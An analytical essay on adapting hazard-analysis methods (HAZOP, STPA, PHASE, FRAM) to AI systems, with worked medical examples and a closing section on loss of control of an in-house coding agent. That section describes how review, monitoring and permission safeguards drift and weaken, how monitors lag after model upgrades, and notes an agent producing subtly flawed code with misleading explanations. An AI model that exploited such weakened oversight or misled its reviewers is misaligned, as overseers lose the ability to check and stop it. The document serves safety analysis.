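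Some critics object to any loosening of oversight in stages. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent in May before this pilot began, that human review under such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes Nolla's third stage. How much it matters depends partly on what the app can prescribe. The company's chief executive considers redness, dryness and peeling the most likely side effects, and pharmacies already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. The short list of drugs is a good example of RIPSHA's error-tolerant design, because it limits the harm even when a reviewer is careless.

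### Six hypothetical rows

In these rows, severity (S) runs from 1 (discomfort) to 3 (lasting harm, such as scars), and likelihood (L) runs from 1 (not expected during the pilot) to 3 (expected several times). The risk rank (R) is S + L − 2, following the pattern of the gas-tank example. "Original" marks a guideword from RIPSHA or ordinary HAZOP, and "added" marks a new one. None of the rows describes a reported event.

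| Subsystem, parameter and guideword | Deviation and cause | Consequence | Without safeguards | Safeguards | With safeguards | Recommendation and who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure: end of advance approval, "premature" (original) | App prescribes alone from patient 101 before physicians have seen enough unusual cases; first 100 patients were too alike | Patient uses an unsuitable drug for up to a week before a physician sees the case | S3, L2, R3 | Performance targets; state approval; weekly review | S3, L1, R2 | Keep advance approval for kinds of patient who were rare among the first 100; physician overseeing reviews |
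| Procedure: testing after a model update, "inadequate" (original) | New version scores some severe acne as moderate; company tested only the part it changed | Patient gets a cream instead of a referral, and scars form | S3, L2, R3 | Separate test system; later review of prescriptions | S3, L1, R2 | Run earlier cases through the new version and restore advance approval for the next 100 patients; chief medical advisor |
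| Equipment: app service, "no" (original) | App is down for two days; hosting company fails | Patient with a bad reaction cannot message a physician and keeps using the drug | S2, L3, R3 | Spare server capacity | S2, L2, R2 | Give patients a telephone number that works without the app; operations manager |
| People: physician's review, "gradually less" (added) | Physicians spend less time on each case every month; earlier prescriptions were nearly all good | Wrong prescriptions pass review, and patients stay on them | S2, L3, R3 | Company reports agreement rate to the state | Unchanged | Put test cases with known errors in the queue; physician overseeing reviews |
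| People: questionnaire, "used for another purpose" (added) | Patients give whatever answers lead to a prescription; app refused them before, or they read advice online | Patient whom the pilot excludes gets an unsuitable drug | S3, L2, R3 | Identity check; face scan | Unchanged | Refer patients who change a disqualifying answer to a clinician; product manager |
| People: physician's name on prescription, "relied on when absent" (added) | Pharmacist assumes that a physician has checked an odd prescription; physicians used to approve them all | Pharmacist does not query it, and patient uses the wrong drug | S2, L2, R2 | Record marks the prescription as AI-initiated | S2, L1, R1 | Show whether a physician has reviewed it; pharmacy manager |

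### Hazards within reach of the original guidewords

RIPSHA's list for restarting equipment after maintenance already includes "premature", where it means reconnecting the electricity too soon. The word also easily fits a handover from physicians to software. The team would then ask how much it can learn from the first 100 patients. Suppose ten of them should trigger a hard stop, and the app catches all ten. An app that misses 20% of hard stops would still have an 11% chance of catching all ten (0.8¹⁰), so meeting the target of zero misses is fairly weak evidence.

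The company also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. These tests are probably good evidence of how well the software reads faces, but they are weaker evidence of how patients answer questions, if the people in those cases had no prescription to gain.

The handover will also reduce the number of recorded near misses, even if the app makes as many mistakes as before. In the first stage, a wrong prescription that a physician stops is a near miss, the indicator that RIPSHA's survey respondents rated highest for avoiding accidents. In the second stage, the same mistake reaches the patient before anyone reviews it. In the third, physicians see most prescriptions only if something visibly goes wrong. Managers who overlook this may take the drop in near misses as a sign that the service has become safer.

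For the update, the team can borrow "inadequate" from RIPSHA's guidewords for pressure testing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to keep test systems separate from live ones and to verify the integrity of its software. An integrity check can confirm that the intended version is running, but not that its decisions are good. The pilot will make a better test possible, because physicians will have judged every case by the 500th patient, and the company could run all of those cases through each new version and examine the differences. A new version that reproduces the old decisions could still make bad ones for kinds of patient who have not yet appeared, so the row also recommends temporarily returning to advance approval.

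In the outage row, the team has to check whether an outage would also disable the safeguards against it. Patients can message a physician at any time, but they do so through the app. The company also offers round-the-clock telehealth, which helps during an outage only if patients can reach it without the app. An ordinary HAZOP team would probably notice this problem, because engineers often check whether an alarm shares a power supply with the pump it monitors.

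### Guidewords for adaptation

A team applying RIPSHA's existing guideword "less" to a physician's review would probably picture a physician hurrying through a case on a busy afternoon. The remedy would be more time or staff. With "gradually less", the team would consider a physician who has plenty of time but expects the next prescription to be good because the last 300 were. Extra staff would not solve that problem, because they would soon form the same expectation.

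The pilot's main performance target may hide the change. Suppose that 8% of the app's prescriptions are wrong and that physicians object only to wrong ones. A careful physician who notices 95% of the errors will disagree with 7.6% of the prescriptions, so agreement will be 92.4% and the app will miss its 95% target. A trusting physician who notices half of the errors will disagree with only 4%, and the app will pass with 96%. The agreement rate depends on both how many errors the app makes and how many the physician notices, so the state could reduce oversight because oversight had already weakened.

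For this reason the worksheet gives no credit for reporting agreement rates. Test cases with known errors would measure the reviewer separately. Physicians could also write down their own choice for a random share of patients before seeing the app's, though this takes longer.

In the third stage, sampling and inattention both reduce the chance of discovering a problem. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them contain a serious mistake without an obvious side effect. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If the physician notices 95% of the mistakes in the sample, the chance of discovering the problem that month is 39%. If the physician notices half, it falls to 23%.

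In another Utah pilot, August AI's, which covers refills of long-term medicines, physicians will continue to check at least 5% of prescriptions in each class of medication, according to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*. Nolla could similarly improve its sample by drawing from each of its eight drugs separately, so that a rarely chosen drug could not go unreviewed for months by chance.

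For a row with "gradually less", the team should also record a starting value, a limit and a date for checking. For example, it might note that physicians spend a median of 90 seconds on a case in the first month, and reopen the row if the median falls below 60 seconds. The limit is a guess until the test cases show whether faster reviews miss more errors. Physicians also become quicker with practice, so a fall in review time is a reason to look more closely, and the company should not punish anyone for it.

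"Used for another purpose" prompts a team to consider patients who choose their questionnaire answers to get a prescription. RIPSHA's parameter "detail" with the guideword "other than" would also lead the team to consider patients who give wrong details, but the team might reasonably blame confusion and recommend clearer questions. Clearer questions can also help patients who want a prescription work out which answers they need to give. So can a clear explanation for a refusal, which honest patients deserve.

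If tretinoin, a common acne treatment, is among the eight drugs, some adults may exaggerate their acne to get it because it also reduces fine wrinkles. The face scan would catch some of them, but the row's rating does not change because the scan would not catch someone who conceals a pregnancy.

Physicians' reviews offer little protection here, because the physicians read the same false answers as the app and could still agree with it nearly 100% of the time. The problem may also not appear in the first stage, if patients have had no time to learn from refusals or from each other. Sending people who change a disqualifying answer to a clinician seems better than blocking them, since some will have corrected an honest mistake, but it won't help with patients who learned which answers would qualify them before they opened the app.

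The last guideword, "relied on when absent", concerns people who continue to count on a safeguard after it has gone. No person writes the prescriptions, but each one carries a clinician's name. During the first stage, a pharmacist can rightly take the name to mean that a physician has approved the drug, but from the second stage on, it also appears on prescriptions that no physician has yet seen. Holland & Knight report that the record identifies these prescriptions as AI-initiated, which reduces the risk. But the first 100 patients' prescriptions are AI-initiated too, so the label does not show whether anyone has checked them. Adding the date of review next to the name would show this.

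The same guideword could add to the outage row. A patient who has relied on the app for months may wait two days for it to return instead of ringing a doctor. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A team that applied only "no" to the service might consider only the cause of the failure and the repair time.

Applying all three new guidewords to every parameter in a 30-parameter worksheet gives the team 90 more combinations to consider. Almousa and colleagues expect a similar complaint about their own resilience prompts and reply that thoughtful placement avoids needless complexity, but they do not measure the extra work. For AI services, a team could limit "gradually less" to safeguards that take effort, "used for another purpose" to steps where someone gains from a particular output, and "relied on when absent" to safeguards that may fail or that managers plan to withdraw.

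These rows also give no evidence that the additions would help a team discover hazards, because the guidewords were based on hazards already identified. In a fairer test, a team would complete the worksheet from the agreement alone before the second stage, then compare its rows a year later with what had happened in the pilot. The state receives monthly reports with figures such as the number of patients and any observed outcomes. For this comparison it would also need reading times, changed answers and pharmacists' queries.

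### The need for a design intent

A HAZOP team needs to know what the designers intended. For a pipe, this includes an intended flow, which the team can check with a meter. The developers of a general-purpose language model do not decide in advance what it should do with each request, whether that is to summarise a contract, write a poem or answer a question about a rash. A team that applied the guide word "other than" to the model's output would therefore have no intended output to compare it with.

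One reply is that companies deploy models for particular jobs, and a team can state the intention of the job. In the Utah pilot, for example, the intention of the step in which the app chooses a treatment could read: "For consenting Utah adults with mild to moderate acne and none of the listed exclusions, choose one of eight medicines or refer the patient to a clinician." A team can apply guidewords to every clause of it. The company also has a strong reason to keep to this intention, because the state's relief from enforcement covers only the service in the agreement.

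The reply works less well for the quality of the choice. The intention has to include something like "choose a suitable medicine", and no meter measures suitability. In the pilot, physicians judge it instead, but two competent physicians may prefer different creams for the same face. The 95% target allows up to five disagreements in 100 without separating the app's errors from reasonable differences of opinion. A team could ask several physicians to judge the same cases and count a choice as a deviation only if all of them reject it. That would make the analysis more reliable, but it would miss mistakes on which physicians are divided.

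A stated intention can also include the hazard. Physicians are supposed to stop approving prescriptions in advance after the first stage, so their stopping is not a deviation from the design. The team wrote the first row only because it considered the purpose of the approvals, which was to keep unsuitable drugs from reaching patients, and asked whether the evidence justified the change. A team that copied its intentions from the pilot's documents could complete the worksheet for the second stage without asking whether that stage was justified.

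The reply fails most clearly when an organisation gives its staff a general assistant. Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples lets its nurses use the language model for whatever they find helpful. If the team writes the intention as "draft replies to patients", a nurse who asks the model to check for a dangerous combination of drugs is deviating, even though the check may prevent harm. But if the team writes "help nurses with their work", almost nothing a nurse does will count as a deviation.

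The team could write a separate intention for each common use and add to the list as nurses find new ones. It would have to learn about new uses from logs or from the nurses, who may not mention anything the rules forbid. Nolla's service may change too. Its chief medical advisor hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. The agreement requires signatures for such changes, which gives a team an occasion to revise its worksheet, whereas a nurse who finds a new use for an assistant does not have to notify anyone.

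## Finding unsafe commands with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the main systems-based alternative to the resilience methods. Analysts who use it treat safety as a problem of control, in which people, software and organisations give commands that may be unsafe in some situations. They start from the harm they want to prevent, so they can examine an AI system even if nobody has specified its correct output. A HAZOP team, by contrast, needs a design intent because it looks for deviations from one. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe commands, and work out why someone might give them.

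### A doctor's decision in four steps

Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that premature infants can develop after their first week. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often detect it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to start antibiotics on suspicion, although the drugs have side effects. *From Silos to Systems* includes the case of a Dutch hospital that is developing a model to predict the infection earlier. The example here uses that setting, but the details are invented. An AI system reads each infant's data and recommends "treat" or "wait", and a doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation.

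The team first names the loss it wants to prevent, the death or injury of an infant. It then names the hazards that could lead to this loss: an infant with sepsis goes without antibiotics (H1), or an infant without sepsis receives them (H2). Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe hazards as states of the whole system, without their causes. A team that wrote "the doctor ignores a warning" would have blamed the doctor before looking for other ways the same harm could happen.

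In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. On this ward, managers set staffing levels and the rules for overriding, and they receive reports on how the doctors work. The doctor orders tests and antibiotics for the infant, and learns about the infant from examinations, test results and the AI's recommendation. An arrow means only that someone can send a command or information, not that anyone obeys the command or that the information arrives.

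In the third step, the team looks for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Doctor does not override "wait" for an infant who has sepsis | H1 |
| Given when it causes harm | Doctor accepts "treat" for an infant who does not have sepsis | H2 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Doctor accepts "treat" hours after an infant with sepsis needed it | H1 |
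| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doctor continues antibiotics after tests have ruled out sepsis | H2 |

The last row is about the antibiotics because duration matters only for commands that continue, and accepting a recommendation is momentary. Each row describes the infant's real condition. The doctor's beliefs about the infant are a possible cause of an unsafe command, so they belong in the fourth step.

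Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but a team can still overlook a situation within a category, such as swapped monitor readings for twins. The team also ignores safeguards at this stage. Even if a senior doctor reviews every decision to wait, the first row stays in the table, because the review might fail. A RIPSHA team would record a lower likelihood for such a row. STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods, so it has none that could become outdated, but managers can rank its results only by how serious the losses are.

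The team then turns each row into a requirement by reversing it. The first row becomes "the doctor must override 'wait' when an infant has sepsis". No doctor could follow this requirement without knowing which infants have sepsis, so the team has to find out why a doctor would fail to override.

In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios. Some explain how a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, the doctor might override the AI's "wait", but the ordering software keeps the AI's choice. Others explain why a controller, meaning whoever or whatever gives the command, would give an unsafe one. The controller may have broken down, followed a poor rule, received a bad command from a controller above it, or had a wrong process model.

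A process model is the controller's picture of the thing it controls. It may be wrong because the controller received false information, misread or ignored correct information, received it late, or had no source for it. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the measured wheel speed of an aircraft with automatic brakes can briefly drop to zero during a skid. The brake computer may then register the aircraft as stationary and stop braking while it is still moving.

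The doctor needs an accurate picture of both the infant and the AI system. Suppose the system recommends "wait" for an infant with sepsis. The doctor may accept because the infant looked well that morning, or because the doctor thinks the system considered a symptom it has no data on. To address the second problem, the screen should list the data behind each recommendation.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They give no figures and are describing their own method, so independent trials by practitioners are better evidence.

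### How adaptation escapes the diagram

A controller needs a goal, the means to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of how the system responds. Harrington's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), takes these conditions from Leveson's work. All four can deteriorate as people adapt to an AI system.

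The doctors' process model can become outdated. Suppose the AI misses 1 case of sepsis in 50 during its first six months, and the doctors learn to trust it when it recommends waiting. The ward then begins to admit younger infants, and the AI misses 1 in 10 cases in this group. The doctors' model was accurate when they formed it, and nobody has told them anything false since, but it doesn't account for the higher miss rate in younger infants.

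Feedback can weaken too, because the doctors discover the AI's mistakes mostly through their own examinations. If 1,000 recommendations to wait include 10 mistakes, doctors who examine every infant might notice 8 of them. If they later examine only a quarter, they will notice about 2. The AI will then seem to make a quarter as many mistakes, which gives the doctors a reason to examine even fewer infants. Some of the infants whose mistakes they missed will become visibly ill later, but staff may blame a fast-moving infection rather than the AI.

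The doctors' goals may also change. If managers start to question every override, a doctor with a doubtful case at night has a new reason to accept the recommendation. If an override also needs a senior colleague's signature, the doctor is less able to act on their own judgement.

A good team could foresee all of this in the fourth step, since Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider ignored feedback and decision rules that become inadequate over time. But the diagram won't show that any of it has happened, because the arrow for examinations looks the same whether doctors examine every infant or one in four.

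Sometimes the structure changes without anyone redrawing it. Harrington points out that most sociotechnical systems were not designed as a whole. For many years, the US Food and Drug Administration regulated medical devices that contained no software. The government later created a separate agency for medical information technology. As more devices began to include software, the two agencies' responsibilities overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. An analyst working from the original division of duties would have missed these gaps.

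### PHASE, an adaptation of STPA to AI

In the revised version of *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon report STPAs of three kinds of AI system. They turned what they learned into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

| System | User's role | Parts analysed | Unsafe commands found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature infants, using linear regression | Doctor makes the final decision | Data collection; model development; clinical use | 9; 12; 12 |
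| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas, using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Patient takes no part in the dosing decision | Device; algorithm design; patient care | 17 for the device |
| Image generation from text for film storyboards | Artist uses it as a tool | Training data; combining models into a product; artist's use | 22; 16; 9 |

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon kept STPA's four steps and changed how analysts interpret them. In the first step, they count losses such as privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury and poor performance. They also draw the system's boundary around the work of developing or using a model. Developers control the data and the design but have much less control over what the model learns.

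For the image generator, the analysts found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, so they analysed one job, creating a filmmaker's storyboard for a client. STPA therefore only partly solves the problem of general-purpose assistants. Analysts don't need to specify a correct output, but they still have to choose a use, and users may find others.

In the second step, PHASE allows the same component to have different roles. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew two diagrams for the sepsis alarm. In one, doctors may ignore the alarm, so the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to use it, so the system is above the doctor and the alarm is a command.

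This is PHASE's most useful change for studying adaptation, and analysts could extend it. Which of the two diagrams applies depends on what the hospital requires, but doctors could move from one to the other by habit. If they accept 99% of recommendations, the system is in effect making the decisions, although no policy has changed.

Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results, because a team that mistakes a command for feedback will still consider what happens if it is missing or late. This is true of a missing alarm, but the mistake matters more when a team assigns responsibilities. If the system is in effect deciding, the ward needs someone to check its decisions, and a diagram with the doctor at the top makes it look as if the doctor already does.

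The third step needed little change. The analysts sorted the unsafe commands into three types: malfunctions (the most common), poor design or misuse, and bad communication between teams. In the fourth step, PHASE adds scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a model does faster than people change the safeguards. The handbook already covers changes over time and warns that people come to use automation in ways its designers did not intend, so Rismani, Dobbe and Moon overstate the novelty when they say that conventional STPA does not typically consider such scenarios. A separate prompt is still useful because it makes the problem harder to forget.

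Several findings concern people and organisations. Frequent false alarms could lead doctors to ignore or disable the sepsis warnings, which would cut off a source of feedback. In the image case, an overloaded team might deliver its safety requirements late, and the product team might then go ahead with filters designed for another use. For the insulin device, however, every unsafe command led to too much or too little insulin. None directly concerned a social or ethical risk, even though the analysts had listed loss of quality of life among the losses.

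The case studies show that analysts can apply STPA to very different AI systems. They are weaker evidence that analysts can use it to predict how people will adapt, because doctors were not yet acting on the sepsis model's output and the insulin algorithm was still at the research stage. The same author led all the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Hospitals already know that staff stop responding to frequent false alarms, so the analysts could predict this without watching anyone use the new system. A less familiar adaptation would have been harder to predict.

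One of the hazards for the sepsis alarm is that the physician misunderstands its output. Under the handbook's rules this is a cause, not a hazard, and starting from it could narrow the search. For example, a physician may know that the system can be wrong and still accept its advice because there are eleven more infants to see.

### Questions about people and organisations

In 2017 a nurse at a hospital in Tennessee gave a patient vecuronium, a drug that paralyses muscles, instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. The unit was badly understaffed. The nurse moved between departments and had less experience in radiology than a specialist. According to Harrington, the hospital's medicine cabinet had been through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had given the same scrutiny to the conditions in which the nurse used it.

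An STPA can include the managers who create such conditions. But an engineer with no training in human factors, the study of how human abilities and limits should shape design, may write "the nurse makes a mistake" without explaining why. Researchers at MIT have developed extensions to STPA to help analysts explain such mistakes.

Stringfellow (2010) argues in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* that pressure for efficiency and changing goals will move a system towards high risk unless its designers account for them. The thesis provides guidewords for analysing people and organisations, and lists factors that often contribute to accidents. The table applies some of these factors to the imaginary ward.

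| Factor | Question for the ward |
|---|---|
| Inadequate assignment of roles | Whose job is it to notice that the recommendations have got worse? |
| Missing or delayed feedback | How long does it take a doctor to learn that "wait" was wrong? |
| Treating goals as independent | Does a target for using fewer antibiotics discourage doctors from overriding "wait"? |
| Local optimisation | Do doctors save time by dropping a check that nurses rely on? |
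| Optimism about uncertain risks | Do managers treat a year without a death as proof of safety? |
| Distance between cause and effect | Would anyone connect a missed case in winter with a staffing cut in spring? |

Stringfellow used the guidewords to analyse the loss of an unmanned Predator aircraft at Nogales, Arizona, and for hazard analysis in several fields.

Megan France's 2017 extension, as Harrington describes it, models how operators interact with the system they control. For the ward, an analyst would ask whether the doctor can predict what will happen after an override. If the AI issues only one recommendation a day, a doctor who expects it to repeat its warning when the infant gets worse may wait too long.

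Harrington extends the analysis to managers and regulators, and provides detailed prompts for analysts with little training in human factors. The method groups the explanations for each unsafe command into four classes. These include cases where the controller has accurate information but still gives the unsafe command, and cases where the information does not adequately show the situation.

This distinction helps analysts study adaptation. Suppose doctors begin to skip examinations and the ward's managers do not add staff. If the managers' reports showed the change, the analyst should look at budgets, competing targets and whether the managers still thought the examinations mattered. If the reports contained only the number of accepted recommendations, the managers had no way to see the problem, and the ward needs better reports. Harrington demonstrates the method on the American system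 for managing the safety of over-the-counter diagnostic tests.

### Monitoring the assumptions

PHASE's guideline advises teams to update their analysis as the product changes, especially if the control diagram changes. This could miss adaptations that leave the diagram unchanged. Leveson and Thomas offer a better trigger by recommending that teams write down the assumptions the analysis depends on and check them while the system is in use.

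Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 after several such assumptions had failed. Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow it even if an air traffic controller told them otherwise. Airlines were supposed to train pilots to do this, and the control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty. But the centre had for some time broken this rule at night, and the airline involved had long not given the training. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible had not done it. Regular checks could have revealed both problems before the collision.

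For each assumption, Leveson and Thomas want a record of how and when someone will check it and what to do if it is false. They call an event that prompts a check a signpost. The ward's record might look like this:

| Assumption | How to check | When to check | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors examine an infant before accepting "wait" | Compare the times of examinations and decisions in a sample of cases | Monthly, and after any staffing cut | Have a second doctor examine these infants, and find out why the first ones stopped |
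| The AI misses no more than 1 case in 50 | Trace every confirmed case back to the earlier recommendations | Quarterly, and after any update | Have doctors decide before they see the recommendation |
| Infants resemble those in the development data | Compare age and weight at birth | When the ward changes whom it admits | Turn off recommendations for the new group |
| Doctors can override without penalty | Survey them confidentially | Twice a year, and after managers set a new target | Remove override counts from doctors' appraisals |

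The ward can also use what Leveson and Thomas call shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true. For example, the software could block "wait" until the doctor has recorded an examination. But busy doctors might adapt to this too by recording examinations they have not done, so the ward would still need the monthly check. Hedging actions, such as having a second doctor available, prepare the ward in case an assumption fails.

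A deployer needs a lot of cooperation to do all this. The supplier has to disclose its own assumptions, such as which infants its data covered, and give notice of updates. The hospital's records have to show when doctors examined an infant as well as what they decided. Someone must have the job of making each check and the authority to act on the result. Leveson and Thomas suggest this person may need to be independent of the project's managers, who are under pressure to meet other goals. They also recommend agreeing in advance how to respond, because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their goals.

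People can hold on to an assumption despite strong evidence against it. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that classified a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The engineers who designed the next plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

The work can be manageable. Leveson wrote a specification of the aircraft collision-avoidance system, including its assumptions, in her spare time over a few months, and signposts reduce the number of routine checks. But a hospital can monitor only the assumptions that someone has thought of. If nurses start to treat "wait" as a reason to look at an infant less often, none of the checks in the table will reveal it, because nobody listed the assumption that nurses would keep to their usual rounds. When harm occurs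 without warning, Leveson and Thomas would have the hospital find out why the indicators missed it and improve the list, but this can protect only later patients.

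## Finding hazards in everyday variability with FRAM

People seldom write down the small habits that keep their work going, so an STPA team can easily leave them off its list of assumptions. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from those habits. Analysts first describe how the work normally gets done, then look for ways its ordinary variations could combine to cause harm. According to Patriarca, analysts first used FRAM to study air accidents and later applied it in factories, shipping and hospitals.

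### How a FRAM analysis works

The analyst first lists the functions, which are the activities that together produce some result. Each function's name includes a verb, as in "check the draft". The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. The doctor's assessment in the table comes from *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management* (McNab, Freestone and colleagues, 2018), which studied how health staff in one part of Scotland deal with possible sepsis outside hospital. The examples in the last column come from the earlier imaginary clinic, where a language model drafts replies to patients.

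| Aspect | What it covers | Doctor assesses a patient | Nurse checks a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | Patient arrives at the consulting room | Draft arrives in the queue |
| Output | The result | Completed assessment | Checked reply |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | Booked appointment | Open patient record |
| Resource | What people need or use up | Thermometer, stethoscope | Nurse's time and attention |
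| Control | What guides or monitors it | Protocol or guidelines | Rule that someone reads every draft |
| Time | Time limits | Ten-minute consultation | Target of replying within a day |

Functions at the edge of the analysis, such as training the nurses, need only an output. Analysts call these background functions and treat them as stable.

Next, the analyst describes how each output varies. It may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The analyst then traces couplings, which exist wherever the output of one function serves as an input, precondition or other aspect of another. A booked appointment, for example, is the output of the receptionist's work and a precondition of the doctor's. The finished diagram shows all the couplings that could matter, but only some operate on any given day, so the analyst works through particular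 situations, such as the Monday after an outage.

Suppose the clinic's drafts vary in length, and the longer ones give the dose near the end. The nurses' reading varies too, and on busy afternoons they read only the opening lines. Most long drafts arrive on quiet days, so nothing goes wrong for months. Then a long draft with a wrong dose arrives on a busy afternoon, and the nurses miss the error. The "resonance" in the method's name is an analogy to physics, where small pushes at the right moments make a swing go high.

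A HAZOP team would probably give "longer draft" and "nurse reads less" a row each and rate both as minor. The FRAM analyst looks at them together, then chooses ways to monitor or damp the variation. The clinic could track how often long drafts coincide with long queues. It could also have the software put the dose in the first line, which would protect patients without requiring nurses to read more.

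FRAM gives analysts little help in choosing which combinations of variation to examine. McNab and colleagues found variation in all 14 of their main functions. Even if each function had only two states, normal and varied, there would be 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. Analysts have to pick a few by judgement, and they can easily miss an unusual combination, which is dangerous because people don't expect it.

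### Watching the work in a children's hospital

Emma Children's Hospital in Amsterdam runs a programme of regular check-ups for children who have had intensive care or early surgery. *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* (Bos, Roorda and colleagues, 2022) used FRAM to compare the programme's design with what happened in its clinics.

To model work-as-imagined, the researchers read 16 protocols and management documents and interviewed ten people who planned or managed the programme. To model work-as-done, they observed eight full follow-up visits, using a template to record functions and the links between them, and attended two meetings where staff discussed the results. They built one model of the plan and four models of work in the clinics, then showed the models to the staff, who asked for only one substantive change.

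The plan described a single multidisciplinary team, but each department had put its team together differently. Staff collected a lot of information about the children but almost none about whether the programme was working. Feedback on long-term results overlapped with other monitoring in the hospital and sometimes did not match it. At one clinic for newborns, the doctor handed each family over to the psychologist in person, and staff also used this meeting to check that they had a signed consent form for research. A manager who knew only the written plan might replace the conversation with a note in the record to save time, and unknowingly remove the consent check.

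Interviews with frontline staff can reveal things that a visitor would not see. McNab and colleagues spoke to 22 people in Scotland, including nurses on the national health helpline who decide how urgently a caller needs attention. One nurse had followed the algorithm when new to the job but no longer looked at it, and now asked callers to hold the phone near the patient so that the nurse could hear the breathing. A worksheet would record this as a departure from procedure. In the interview, the nurse also explained doing it because the extra questions were more helpful.

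It is less clear whether they were more helpful. McNab and colleagues found no association between the urgency the helpline assigned and the chance that a patient went into hospital with suspected sepsis. FRAM is good at revealing adaptations like this one, but analysts need outcome data to judge them.

Both studies also describe the work during only one period. An analyst who visits once will see a new habit without knowing what it replaced. For an AI system, the analyst should observe the work before launch and again several months later, preferably with the same template.

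### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) contains the most detailed use of FRAM on a current AI system. It analyses loss of control of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with limited supervision, inside the company that developed it. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm.

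The company is generic. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed it from AI developers' published documents, legislation and research on controlling AI systems. They assumed it already had reasonable safeguards: people review the agent's code, software monitors its activity, its access is restricted, and employees can report problems. They rejected HAZOP because it depends on a clear design intent.

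Their model has six functions, four of which they examined for variation.

| Function | Who performs it | How the output varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | Developer | Instructions range from precise to vague; approvals range from careful to automatic |
| Generate and run code changes | AI agent | Code ranges from correct to subtly flawed; explanations range from accurate to misleading |
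| Integrate changes into the company's code | Automated tests and a human reviewer | Tests catch familiar faults; human review ranges from thorough to cursory |
| Monitor the agent | Monitoring software and analysts | May miss problems, raise false alarms or report late |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Background function, treated as stable |
| Set and maintain policies and permissions | Safety, security and senior staff | Background function, treated as stable except in the study of drift |

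Three features of the diagram guided the rest of the analysis. The decision to accept a change depends on four sources: the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's policies and the monitor's assessment. The policies influence all four working functions at once. Monitoring takes place after a session ends, so the reviewer may accept the code before the result arrives. Carlucci and colleagues then considered what would happen if several functions were merely acceptable at the same time, and identified four patterns.

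### Drift in several safeguards at once

In the first pattern, every safeguard weakens a little for a good reason. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The requirements for review stay the same while the number of submissions grows. These changes respond to the same pressures, mainly productivity, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agent, so they reduce the safety margin at the same time.

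Some invented numbers show how this can happen without a decision. Suppose developers submit 100 changes in the first month and the reviewers have 50 hours for them, which is 30 minutes each. If submissions grow by 10% a month and the reviewers' hours stay fixed, the time per review after n months is:

30 / 1.1ⁿ minutes

It halves to 15 minutes in about seven months and falls below 10 minutes within a year, even though a person must still review every change.

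Small changes in several safeguards can combine to have a much larger effect than a change in any one of them. Suppose that review, monitoring and automated tests each miss 10% of dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, 1 dangerous change in 1,000 will get past all three. If each miss rate doubles to 20%, 8 in 1,000 will. The misses may also stop being independent, because the same unfamiliar kind of flaw can escape a hurried reviewer, a trimmed list of monitoring rules and an old set of tests. In the worst case, all three miss the same 20% of dangerous changes, and 200 in 1,000 get through.

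Carlucci and colleagues had classed policy-setting as a background function because policies hardly change during a single coding task. But policies do change over months, so the analysts moved the function into the foreground for this pattern alone. They would have missed the pattern if they had kept to the original time frame. It is therefore worth checking how long each background function in a FRAM model will stay stable.

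To monitor drift, Carlucci and colleagues recommend regularly measuring the number of submissions relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, the number and age of exceptions, and the delay between an alert and a response. They would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because details of a company's safeguards could help someone get around them. These indicators track drift better than an incident count, which may stay at zero throughout.

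### A new model, old code and persuasive explanations

The second pattern appears suddenly, when the company upgrades the agent. The new model behaves differently, but the monitoring still reflects what staff learned from the old one. The gap is widest if employees get the new model before the company has finished testing it or updating its monitors. A company could reduce the risk by having someone recheck each safeguard before an upgrade.

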